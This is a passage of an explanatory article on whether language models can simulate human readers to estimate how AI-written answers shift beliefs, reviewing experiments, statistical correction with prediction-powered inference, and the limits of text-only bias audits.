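1. Write a profile of a reader. One of the profiles that Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, give their models starts with "A 39-year-old man living in the US" and goes on to list his education, his politics and his household appliances.
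2. Add the reader's prior belief, for example that he rates the drug's chance of doing more good than harm at 60 out of 100.
3. Insert one of the two answers.
4. Ask the question that human participants would get, and request only a number in reply.
5. Repeat this for many profiles, and several times for each profile.
6. Subtract the average reply after the harm-first answer from the average after the benefit-first one.

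The repetition in the fifth step matters only if the model's output is random. Researchers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model gives nearly the same reply each time, so all the variety among simulated readers must come from their profiles.

A researcher can also give a model the same person's profile twice, with a different AI answer each time, and subtract one predicted belief from the other. The difference is only the model's guess at the effect on that person, and no experiment on that person could check it.

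### Three things to get right

A simulation can aim at the distribution of responses, meaning how many people give each reply. It can aim at the response of a particular individual. Or it can aim at the treatment effect, here the difference that the choice of answer makes. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another, as these invented averages for Drug X show:

| | After benefit-first answer | After harm-first answer | Effect |
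|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 47 | 9 |
| Simulation A | 68 | 59 | 9 |
| Simulation B | 52 | 51 | 1 |

Simulation A is 12 points too high in both groups and still gets the effect exactly right. Simulation B is never more than 4 points out and misses almost the whole effect. If $b_1$ and $b_0$ are a simulation's errors in the two groups, its error in the effect is

$$b_1 - b_0,$$

so errors cancel when they are equal and add up when they have opposite signs. A researcher who checks a simulation only against people who read nothing, or only against opinion polls, learns nothing about this difference.

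*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, a 2025 study, reports a real case of the same mismatch. It ran nine laboratory experiments from operations management on 11 models. The larger models usually reproduced the statistical conclusions (one with 72 billion parameters did so for seven of the nine), but the spread of their responses did not match that of the human responses.

Individuals are harder to simulate, although detailed information helps. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to a model. The model predicted the participants' answers to a general social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced those answers two weeks later. So if someone gave the same answer 80% of the time, the model would match about 68% of their answers.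 This is a good result for stable opinions, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict how an unfamiliar text would change them. The evidence on individuals is also mixed. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), a *Science News* article, covers a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not replicate the views of the people they represented.

### The favourable early evidence

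Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether language models can predict treatment effects, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, prompted GPT-4 to respond as the participants would, and compared its responses across conditions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones, making them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

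The version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't be mainly due to GPT-4 having read the results during training.

However, the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error, because it would still be 1 if every predicted effect were twice the true one. The researchers also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once. The correlations there were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are probably the better guide for anyone comparing two accurate answers, because ranking several similar messages about one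 subject is harder than telling a strong treatment from a weak one across 70 different experiments.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) simulated a larger set of 156 studies, most of them built around short written scenarios in psychology and management. According to the summary in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the published main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, such as a frame working only on people who know little about the subject. The simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were statistically significant where the original study had found no significant effect.

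Those false alarms make the 73% to 81% less impressive. Journals mostly publish significant effects, so a simulation that produced an effect in the common-sense direction for every experiment would reproduce most published results. An auditor needs a method that also gives a null result when a difference in wording has no effect.

Simulations are likely to produce false alarms for two reasons. Researchers can easily add simulated readers until even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Simulated readers also tend to vary less than people do, which inflates any effect measured in standard deviations. Suppose the benefit-first answer raises belief by 3 points among both people and simulated readers. With the human standard deviation of 22.5 points, Cohen's d is 0.13. If the simulated readers' standard deviation is only 10 points, d is 0.3, even though the model predicted the 3-point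 change exactly.

The closest of these efforts to framing research is a replication of 45 published studies in media psychology and communication, which the review *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes. The replication used more than 19,000 simulated participants, all running on Claude 3.5, and reproduced 76% of the main effects and 68% of all 133 effects.

### Starting from the reader's real belief

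Those studies compared averages, whereas *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) matched each simulated reader to a real one. The researchers recruited 391 people in the UK, who rated their agreement with a statement on each of three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and rated each statement again after reading three comments from a Reddit debating forum. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after ratings. Participants also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

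Six models then simulated every participant. The prompt contained the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic, real starting position and the same three comments. In the table, one step is the distance between neighbouring points on the scale. The bias is the average human rating minus the average simulated rating, and the error measures how far the simulated ratings were from the human ones, regardless of direction.

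| Model | Bias (steps) | Average error (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |

Only Llama's bias was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5-Mini had the second-largest error but the smallest bias, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

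The five unbiased models were given each person's starting position, which made the task much easier. Three comments rarely overturn an opinion, so the starting position roughly predicts the final one. When Pohl and colleagues had the models first infer each person's starting position from the rest of the profile, all six got the distribution of starting positions wrong and produced significantly biased final positions.

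Even with the real starting positions, the simulated readers differed from people in three ways. Most of the models chose the neutral position too often and the extreme ones too rarely. All of them changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less. Their rankings of the comments were unrelated to the human rankings, with average agreement between −0.04 and 0.02 on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

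The second difference matters when counting belief switches. Suppose 20 out of 100 people move from −1 to 1 after reading an answer, and the rest don't move. The average movement is 0.4 steps, with 20 switches. If 40 out of 100 simulated readers move from −1 to 0 instead, the average is still 0.4 steps, but there are no switches.

The rankings may be the more serious problem, because comparing two versions of an answer requires predicting which one people will find more convincing, and the models could not do this for comments on the same topic. People disagreed with one another about the comments, which limits how well any model could predict their rankings, but the models gave similar rankings whichever person they were simulating.

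Pohl and colleagues tested one kind of framing by showing half of the participants each statement in a reversed form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." The wording had no significant effect on how much people's views changed after reading the comments. Support for a basic income fell by 0.43 steps among people who saw the positive statement and 0.36 among those who saw the negative one. Among readers simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, it fell by 0.54 steps with the positive statement and 0.05 with the negative one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.50 and 0.13. The difference between the two wordings was significant for both models. An auditor who relied on either model would have reported a framing effect that was not significant in people.

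Profiles mattered much less than starting beliefs. When the researchers removed the demographics, the personality scores or both from the prompts of three models, accuracy didn't consistently get better or worse. Almost none of these traits predicted how people's views changed, so they gave the models little useful information. For Drug X, a researcher would do better to ask real patients what they already think of the drug than to describe their age, education and personality in more detail.

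### Realistic responses and wrong effects

Many researchers check a simulation by seeing whether its responses look like human ones. Li and Ji tested whether passing this check indicates that a simulation also reproduces treatment effects. They used a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either no intervention or one of 11, such as a message about the scientific consensus. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants could work to have trees planted. Three models each simulated every participant.

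For each model, Li and Ji measured realism as the average distance between a person's response and the simulated one, and accuracy as the average distance between the true and the simulated treatment effect. They compared the models against two simple regressions fitted to human responses. All figures are on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Error in individual responses | Error in treatment effects |
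|---|---|---|
| Two regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Three language models, basic prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Three language models, prompt with examples | 22.8–25.0 | Higher than with the basic prompt in 8 of 9 cases |
| Three language models, prompt with a theory | Mixed | 5.4–5.8 |

The models were almost as realistic as the regressions, but their errors in estimating the effects were about twice as large. An error of 9 points is as large as the difference between the two Drug X answers.

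The last two rows of the table show the results of trying to improve the prompt. Researchers usually have to choose a prompt before they know any treatment effects, so Li and Ji chose theirs using only data from people who had received no intervention. The most realistic prompt added the responses of six similar people, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for the tree-planting task rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the model reason through a psychological theory in which values lead to beliefs, beliefs to personal norms, and norms to action. It made the estimates more accurate in eight of the nine combinations, but its results for realism were too mixed for a researcher to have reliably picked it.

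Across countries, the correlation between the error in responses and the error in effects was only 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.19. Part of the reason may be noise in the human data, which weakens any correlation. An average country had about 960 participants, or roughly 80 in each of the 12 groups. If responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would put the measured effect in such a country about 3 points from the true one on average, so even a perfect simulation would appear to be off by that much. Noise can't explain why the models did worse than the regressions, since both were tested against the same data, although the regressions had the advantage of being fitted to human responses.

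Li and Ji found that one likely source of the errors was that simulated readers acted on their beliefs much more consistently than people do. Among people, the correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees planted was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated responses, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour in people.

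All three models in this study (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and old by 2026, and newer ones may well estimate effects better. But with any model, simulated responses can be realistic while the estimated effects are wrong. The same pattern appeared in two further climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

### A reader that forgets

Language models often have too much information available to simulate ordinary readers well. Someone who has just read about Drug X may not remember which group had the 2% bleeding rate, but a model with the whole answer in its prompt can look it up. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) built a simulated reader that reads an article, writes a short note of what a person would retain, and then answers questions using only that note.

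The researchers compared the simulation with 30 science and engineering undergraduates, who answered six questions on each of 30 research topics before and after reading a news story, a scientific abstract or a social media post. The table shows the results as the researchers added each feature to the simulation. The mismatch measures how far the simulation's overall shares of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers are from the students' shares, and zero is a perfect match. The correlation is between simulated and human gains in knowledge.

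| Simulated reader | Mismatch in answers | Correlation with human gains |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 4.95 | −0.06 |
| + five reader profiles | 4.90 | −0.04 |
| + answers from a memory note | 4.61 | 0.07 |
| + "I do not know" option | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| + states a probability for each option | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Profiles again made little difference. Allowing the model to admit ignorance helped most. When the researchers had the model state probabilities and drew an answer at random from them, the overall shares became almost identical to the students'. Some of that closeness is unsurprising, because they had tuned the simulator to match the students' answers. Drawing answers at random also cut the mismatch by 95% but did not improve the correlation with human gains, as Li and Ji found in a different setting.

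Soós and colleagues trained a news-writing model on articles that the simulator had rated as informative, then tested the model's articles on real readers rather than simulated ones. These readers gained 78% of the knowledge they could have gained, compared with 72% for readers of the best rival system's articles. This is encouraging, but the two systems also differed in how they wrote the articles, so the simulator may not be the reason for the improvement.

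The memory note is still a good idea for framing experiments. A model that can see both sentences about Drug X while it replies has little reason to give the first one extra weight. If it replies from a note that tends to keep the opening and drop the rest, the order of the sentences can matter, as it may for people. But nobody has shown that a model forgets the same things as a human reader, and this study's questions tested knowledge, not attitudes or judgements.

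### Many models, one opinion

Running the same simulation on several models might cancel out their errors, but only if the errors are different. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models from 11 companies with people who had highlighted passages in 120 web documents for their own purposes. The models ranked each document's sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

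In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model therefore chose 14. On average, two readers had 4.1 of their choices in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of this overlap arises because everyone favours sentences of certain lengths and in certain positions. Two readers shared only 0.6 more sentences than these preferences alone would produce, and the two models shared 2.8 more. These two models are unusually alike, and about half of their extra agreement, compared with readers, comes from how the researchers selected the sentences. But the median pair of models also agreed more than twice as much as two readers did, and pairs of newer models agreed more than pairs of older ones.

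The best models agreed with a reader about as much as another reader did, so the models predict readers better than the title suggests. Even knowing what everyone else had highlighted would predict only about 0.8 of a person's choices beyond what position and length predict, and the best model predicted 0.7. The models' weakness is their lack of variety, so if ten models all treat the bleeding figure as the most important fact about Drug X, that isn't ten independent pieces of evidence that patients will too.

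Highlighting a sentence is also different from believing it, and the prompt asked the models which sentences were important, not which ones a particular person would mark. A prompt with varied profiles might produce more variety, although it did not for the comment rankings in Pohl and colleagues' study.

### When the prompt names the experiment

Language models are trained on many descriptions of famous psychology experiments, so a model that shows a framing effect might be responding to the frame or repeating a result from its training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these possibilities using Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and an invented problem with the same structure. Some prompts named the psychological effect, and others presented the choice as a routine task. The framing effect is the share choosing the certain option when the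 outcomes are described as gains, minus the share choosing it when they are described as losses. It was 50 percentage points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment.

| Prompt | Disease problem | Invented problem |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 2 | 2 |
| Names the effect | 62 | 79 |
| Names the effect, describes a sceptical person | −32 | −46 |

When the prompt didn't name the framing effect, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the certain option in both wordings. Naming the effect in the prompt made the model show a larger effect than people do. Adding one sentence about being sceptical and independent-minded reversed the effect.

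These results don't fit the simplest kind of memorization. A model that had merely stored the answer to the disease problem should have shown the effect there even when the prompt didn't name it, and should have shown a weaker effect on the invented problem. Bose suggests that the model may have learned what framing experiments are supposed to find and reproduces it when the prompt mentions one. The model may also treat the name as an instruction. Under either explanation, if a researcher's prompt says "you are taking part in a study of framing", that sentence could produce the simulated effect. This resembles a demand effect, but is far stronger than those Mummolo and Peterson looked for in people.

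The evidence comes from one model and one problem of each kind. The prompts also lacked the detailed profiles that simulations normally use. GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments suggests that models can predict some effects without having seen the results. An easy precaution is to run each simulation with several neutral descriptions of the task and check whether the effect persists.

### Do newer models make better readers?

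Hoq and Weninger compared how a recent model and two small, older ones simulated the same experiment. In the original, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, with or without a label showing an AI system's verdict. The label raised the average rating slightly (d of about 0.11, using a common conversion). The simulated effect was about 0.09 for GPT-5.2, 0.06 for Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and 0.9 for Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. All three effects were in the right direction, but Llama's was about eight times as large as the human one.

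GPT-5.2 also came closest to reproducing people's preference for headlines that favoured their own side. People rated these about half a point above headlines that favoured the other side, and GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of this gap, Gemma 36% and Llama none. Across combinations of headline, label and political group, the changes that labels caused in GPT-5.2's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes in people's ratings. Gemma's correlation was 0.85, so GPT-5.2's main advantage over Gemma was that its changes were closer in size to the human ones.

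This is much better than Li and Ji's results suggest, but it is one experiment, and a label reading "Inaccurate" is a more obvious signal than a change of emphasis. The same model, GPT-5.2, was only moderately accurate in Pohl and colleagues' study, behind the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. Pohl and colleagues also tested models of different sizes from two families. Larger models generally had a lower average error, but systematic bias did not vary consistently with size.

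Training a model on experiments may help more than making it larger. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses 63 of the studies that Cui and colleagues released as training material. The human results in that collection are published summary statistics, so the researchers had to synthesize the individual respondents. A model trained this way could learn how large effects usually are, which GPT-4 got wrong, but it has no data from real individuals to learn from.

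## Correcting simulated readers with human data

Simulated readers sometimes predict an effect almost exactly and sometimes miss it by a wide margin, and nobody knows in advance which will happen for a new pair of answers. How much this matters depends on how researchers use the simulation. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish three approaches in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Some researchers show that simulated and human responses match in one setting, then treat them as interchangeable in a related setting where they have no human data. Others use simulation only to choose which experiments to run on people. The third approach, statistical calibration, uses a sample of human responses to correct the error in a larger set of simulated ones.

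### Why a good match isn't enough

Simulated readers can be treated as interchangeable with human readers only if their responses are accurate and their errors are unrelated to whatever the experiment varies. Errors that differ between the two answers being compared distort the estimated effect. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but using them in a regression biased the result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

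A researcher could rule out such errors by collecting human responses to the same texts, but then she would no longer need simulated responses in their place. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for using these models in research, concludes that simulated subjects should "amplify, rather than fully replace" human ones.

In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) argues instead that a well-calibrated model can replace many human studies that estimate averages. But Yang's proof leaves a bias term that more training data removes only if the model also becomes more flexible, and the proposed procedure relies on calibration data to check that bias. Yang also excludes experiments unlike anything in the training data. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far a calibration carries over to new cases.

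### The basic correction

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, doesn't assume that the predictions are accurate. Let $Y$ be a person's response to a text, and $f$ the simulated response for the same profile and text. The average human response is

$$E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y - f].$$

Simulation alone can estimate the first term. The second is the average human-minus-simulated gap, which the researcher estimates from shared cases, where she has both responses. With $N$ simulated responses and $n$ shared cases, the corrected estimate is

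$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i),$$

where $\tilde f_j$ are the responses in the large simulated set. If the simulation is 12 points too high on average, the first term is 12 points too high and the second is 12 points lower to match. To estimate an effect, the researcher calculates this for each answer and subtracts. Each answer gets its own correction, so the errors don't have to be equal.

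Suppose a company simulates a very large number of patients, and the benefit-first answer raises their belief in Drug X by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the harm-first one. It also randomly assigns 1,600 real patients, 800 to each answer, and simulates each of them reading the same answer. In these shared cases, the simulated effect is 0.28 and the human effect is 0.12. The corrected estimate is

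$$0.30 + (0.12 - 0.28) = 0.14.$$

The same sum can be written as 0.12 + (0.30 − 0.28). The human experiment supplies the 0.12, and the simulation adjusts it by only 0.02. The simulated effect was slightly smaller among the 1,600 patients than in the larger set, perhaps because random assignment happened to put more sceptical patients in the benefit-first group. The correction compensates for this kind of chance imbalance.

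Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tried their method on seven problems, including counting spiral galaxies and relating income to health insurance. Treating the predictions as real data gave intervals that missed the true value every time. In the six problems for which they report sample sizes, the corrected method needed 15% to 60% fewer real measurements than a method that ignored the predictions.

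### What the simulation is worth

The variance of the corrected average is

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the simulated responses and $\sigma_{Y-f}$ is that of the gaps. More simulation shrinks the first term to almost nothing, but only more people can shrink the second. The second term can even exceed $\sigma_Y^2/n$, the variance from using the human responses alone. If human and simulated responses vary equally and have a correlation of $r$, then $\sigma_{Y-f}^2 = 2(1-r)\sigma_Y^2$, so the correction makes the estimate less precise whenever $r$ is below 0.5.

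Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulation a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde f} - \bar f).$$

Here $\bar Y$ and $\bar f$ are the human and simulated averages in the shared cases, and $\bar{\tilde f}$ is the average of the large simulated set. A weight of 1 gives the basic correction and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. With unlimited simulation, the variance is

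$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n},$$

which is lowest when $\lambda = r\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$. At that weight, it equals $\sigma_Y^2(1-r^2)/n$. A human sample of $n$ is therefore worth at most $n/(1-r^2)$ people. In large samples, tuning the weight never makes the estimate less precise than human data alone, because the weight can fall to zero.

When an experiment compares two answers, the formula applies to each group separately, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. So $r$ is the correlation between individual human and simulated responses among people who read the same answer.

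| Correlation $r$ | Most that 1,000 people can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from a human sample a third larger. In the Drug X example, if simulated and real patients vary equally, the best weight is also 0.5 and the estimate becomes 0.13, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.21. The interval from the human data alone is 0.02 to 0.22.

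Gains in real studies have been smaller. In 2025, David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon proposed the mixed-subjects design, which combines human and simulated subjects in one study and analyses them with prediction-powered inference. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and that the combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. The formula above, adjusted for the limited amount of simulation, gives an $r$ of about 0.35. Another team found gains of up to 14% on two large social surveys.

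Better models should raise these figures, but people's inconsistency limits how far. If half of the variation in replies is noise that would change from one day to the next, a model that perfectly predicted the other half would have an $r^2$ of 0.5, and the human sample would be at most as informative as one twice its size.

Even with a good simulation, therefore, most of the money goes to recruiting people. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that divides a budget between people and simulated readers. In its example, a person costs $5, a simulated response costs one cent, and the budget is $5,000. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated readers, each simulated under both conditions, which puts 97% of the money into people. The expected standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000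 people and no simulation. This large gain comes from made-up data, however, in which the correlations between human and simulated responses are about 0.64 and 0.77 in the two groups.

Asking readers for their beliefs beforehand reduces the amount of human data needed as much as simulated responses do when both correlate equally with readers' final beliefs, and the beliefs stated beforehand often correlate more strongly. A simulated response that mostly repeats the reader's starting belief adds almost no information once the analysis accounts for that belief.

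### Why a correlation across studies doesn't supply r

Published tests of simulation often report much higher correlations, such as the 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the measured effects across 70 experiments. A company that planned its sample by putting 0.85 into the formula would count each person as 3.6 people and recruit far too few.

The 0.85 correlation measures how well the model distinguishes experiments with large effects from those with small ones. The formula depends on how well the model predicts which readers of the same answer will end up with a higher opinion of the drug. A model could predict the average response to every text perfectly but predict the same response for every reader of a text. Its correlation across studies would be 1. In any one experiment, though, its average for the shared cases would equal its average for the large simulated set, so $\bar{\tilde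 f} - \bar f$ would be zero and the corrected estimate would just be the human one. The model's accurate averages would help only a researcher who used them without correction.

The relevant correlation also changes if every participant reads both answers. Chen and colleagues show that $r$ is then the correlation between the actual and simulated differences in each person's responses, which can be higher or lower than the correlation for single responses. For example, a model might predict who likes Drug X but not whose opinion depends on the opening sentence.

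### People and texts that represent the target

The correction assumes that the shared cases and the large simulated set come from the same population of readers and texts, and that the researcher wants to describe that population. The safest way to meet these assumptions is to select the shared cases at random. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which is about AI graders rather than simulated readers, recommends drawing the cases for human checking at random within each condition.

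Both sets must also use the same model and prompt. If the researcher replaces the model, she can keep the human data but has to simulate the shared cases again. If she chooses the prompt that best fits the shared cases, the gap between simulated and human readers will look smaller than it is. She can avoid this by using one part of the human data to choose the prompt and another to make the correction.

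The main assumption fails for a new kind of answer. Suppose the company's 1,600 patients read answers that list benefits and harms, and the simulation overstated the effect by 0.16. The company then introduces answers that open with a patient's story. Simulated readers show an effect of 0.40 for these, and subtracting 0.16 gives 0.24. But if stories affect real readers more than simulated ones, the true effect might be 0.45. Simulating another million readers would only narrow the interval around 0.24, and the company couldn't detect the mistake from its data.

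Reweighting can fix some mismatches between the human sample and the target population. If 30% of the participants but 60% of the target readers are over 65, the company can give each older participant a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 4/7. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this works if the human sample includes every type of case in the target population and if cases of the same type get the same responses in both. Reweighting can't fix the mismatch here because nobody in the company's experiment read an answer that opened with a story. There are no responses to give extra weight, so the company has to test some of the new answers on people.

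The correction also removes bias only on average over many possible samples, so with few shared cases the estimated gap can be badly wrong. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the gap reliably would do just as well with the human data alone. For a single pair of answers, the human data alone would often work just as well.

### From screening to a corrected estimate

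Simulation is more useful when a company has hundreds of answers to compare and can't test them all. A workable sequence is:

1. Define the questions and readers of interest, and generate pairs of answers to a random sample of those questions, say 500 pairs.
2. Simulate readers for all 500 pairs and sort the pairs by predicted effect.
3. Randomly choose some pairs from each part of the ranking, and test them on people from the target population.
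4. Simulate the same people reading the same answers, and use the gaps to correct the average for all 500 pairs.
5. Report the human-only and corrected estimates together, along with the uncorrected simulation.

Statistical significance in the simulation is a poor way to sort the pairs. Hullman and colleagues report that the simulations by Cui and colleagues, which reproduced up to 81% of published main effects, also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. At those rates, if 50 of the 500 pairs had a real effect, the simulation would flag about 41 of them and about 374 of the other 450. A flagged pair would be no more likely than any other to have a real effect. Sorting by predicted effect size may work better, though models are most likely to predict the wrong direction when effects are small.

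Testing only the pairs with the largest simulated effects would spoil the correction, because the simulation has probably exaggerated those most. In this invented example, the company tests 20 pairs from each group:

| Simulated effect | Share of pairs | Simulated average | Human minus simulated | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Small | 80% | 0.225 | −0.10 | 0.125 |
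| All pairs | 100% | 0.30 | −0.16 | 0.14 |

The −0.16 in the last row is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the 500 pairs. Averaging the gaps for the 40 tested pairs without weights would give −0.25 and a corrected effect of 0.05. Using only the large group would give −0.10, which has the wrong sign.

The margin of error should reflect how much the gaps vary from pair to pair, because the peculiarities of a pair affect everyone who reads it. The correlation across effects matters here because a simulation that ranks the pairs well leaves less variation to correct. But the company has to estimate this correlation from its own tested pairs, which resemble one another far more than 70 unrelated experiments do. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using past studies with both human and simulated responses to predict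 which survey questions will be hardest to correct, so that researchers can assign more people to those.

Reporting the human-only estimate beside the corrected one lets others see how much the conclusion depends on simulation. In the Drug X experiment, the two differ by 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the weight. If the difference is much larger than chance would explain, that suggests the tested cases weren't a random sample or the simulation treated them differently from the rest.

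## Do text-only audits miss effects that matter?

Because scoring texts is so much cheaper than recruiting readers, a company has a reason to pay for readers only if the scores leave out something important. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Text-only audits score what a model writes, not what its readers come to believe.
2. Two answers can get the same score and affect readers differently, or get different scores and affect readers equally.
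3. Some of the effects that the scores miss are large, lasting or widespread enough to matter.
4. Experiments with readers can detect these effects at a bearable cost.

### What an audit is for

A defender of text-only audits can argue that they don't need to do more than score text. If a model writes more careful essays for one party than for the other, it treats the other party's supporters unfairly even if neither essay changes anyone's mind. Comparing the texts is the right way to find that problem, and Anthropic's paired prompts are designed to detect it.

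This is a good defence of audits as checks on how a model treats its users. But people also worry about bias because a slight tilt, repeated across millions of conversations, could change what the public believes. A company that responds to this worry with an even-handedness score is treating it as evidence about readers, so it matters whether the score predicts how answers change readers' beliefs.

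### Flags and effects

The table sorts some examples by whether a typical audit would flag the text and whether the text affected its readers. The examples didn't all go through the same audit, so the rows are a guess at what a typical audit would flag.

| | Readers affected | No measurable effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit would probably flag it** | Chatbots with a partisan bias | Headlines with emotive words, compared with milder versions |
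| **Audit would probably pass it** | One expert quoted on each side of a lopsided question; true news stories about deaths after vaccination | Routine rewordings |

Audits are right about partisan chatbots and routine rewordings, and their errors fall in the other two cells. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports that people who used partisan models were significantly more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched the model's bias, even when they supported the other party. Routine rewordings are probably the largest group, but researchers rarely publish experiments on differences that nobody expects to matter, so it is hard to say how often audits are right overall.

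### Milder words, same readers

Replacing emotive words is an obvious way to improve a text's score in an audit of tone. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether it also changes how readers respond. They took ten opinion headlines and subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, choosing the ones that conservatives in a pilot study trusted least. They had OpenAI's o3-mini replace charged words with milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission".

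The researchers recruited 179 Republicans and analysed the responses of 176. Each participant saw all ten headlines, each randomly shown in its original or milder version. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether the headline was trustworthy, whether it told the whole story, and whether they were open to considering its perspective. Afterwards they rated its bias against conservatives from 0 to 6. The researchers also had o3-mini simulate every participant.

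A second experiment, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, started with the same headlines but let o3-mini change how they presented the issue. The rewritten civil rights headline said that people "viewed" the policy as permitting discrimination. Both experiments were preregistered.

The table shows the average difference between the rewritten and original headlines among conservatives, in scale points. Bold marks significant differences.

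| Rating of the headline | Milder words, people | Milder words, simulated | Reframed, people | Reframed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | **−0.44** | **−0.34** | **−0.96** |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | **0.27** | **0.37** | **0.54** |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | **0.25** | **0.15** | **0.50** |
| Open to its perspective | 0.04 | **0.29** | **0.19** (both parties) | **0.55** |

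The milder words had no significant effect on people, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a small effect. For trust, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17. Five other OpenAI models that simulated the same participants also predicted significant improvements in all four ratings. A model that rates a headline's bias does much the same task as an automated grader in an audit, so an auditor who used any of these six models would probably have reported improvements that readers didn't notice.

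When a separate group of 100 conservatives compared both versions side by side, they did rate the milder ones as less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1. This gap is equivalent to about 0.22 points on the 0 to 6 scale, more than twice the difference in the main experiment, though the two estimates are just about compatible. Side-by-side ratings, like those in the study of 24 models, may therefore overstate what an ordinary reader would notice.

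The deeper rewrite improved conservatives' ratings, and liberals' trust in the headlines also rose, by 0.16 points. Three of the six models had wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals. Results from all six also suggested that the rewrite would work best on people who identify strongly with their political side. Among real participants, it worked best on people with little trust in the media, and strength of identification made no difference.

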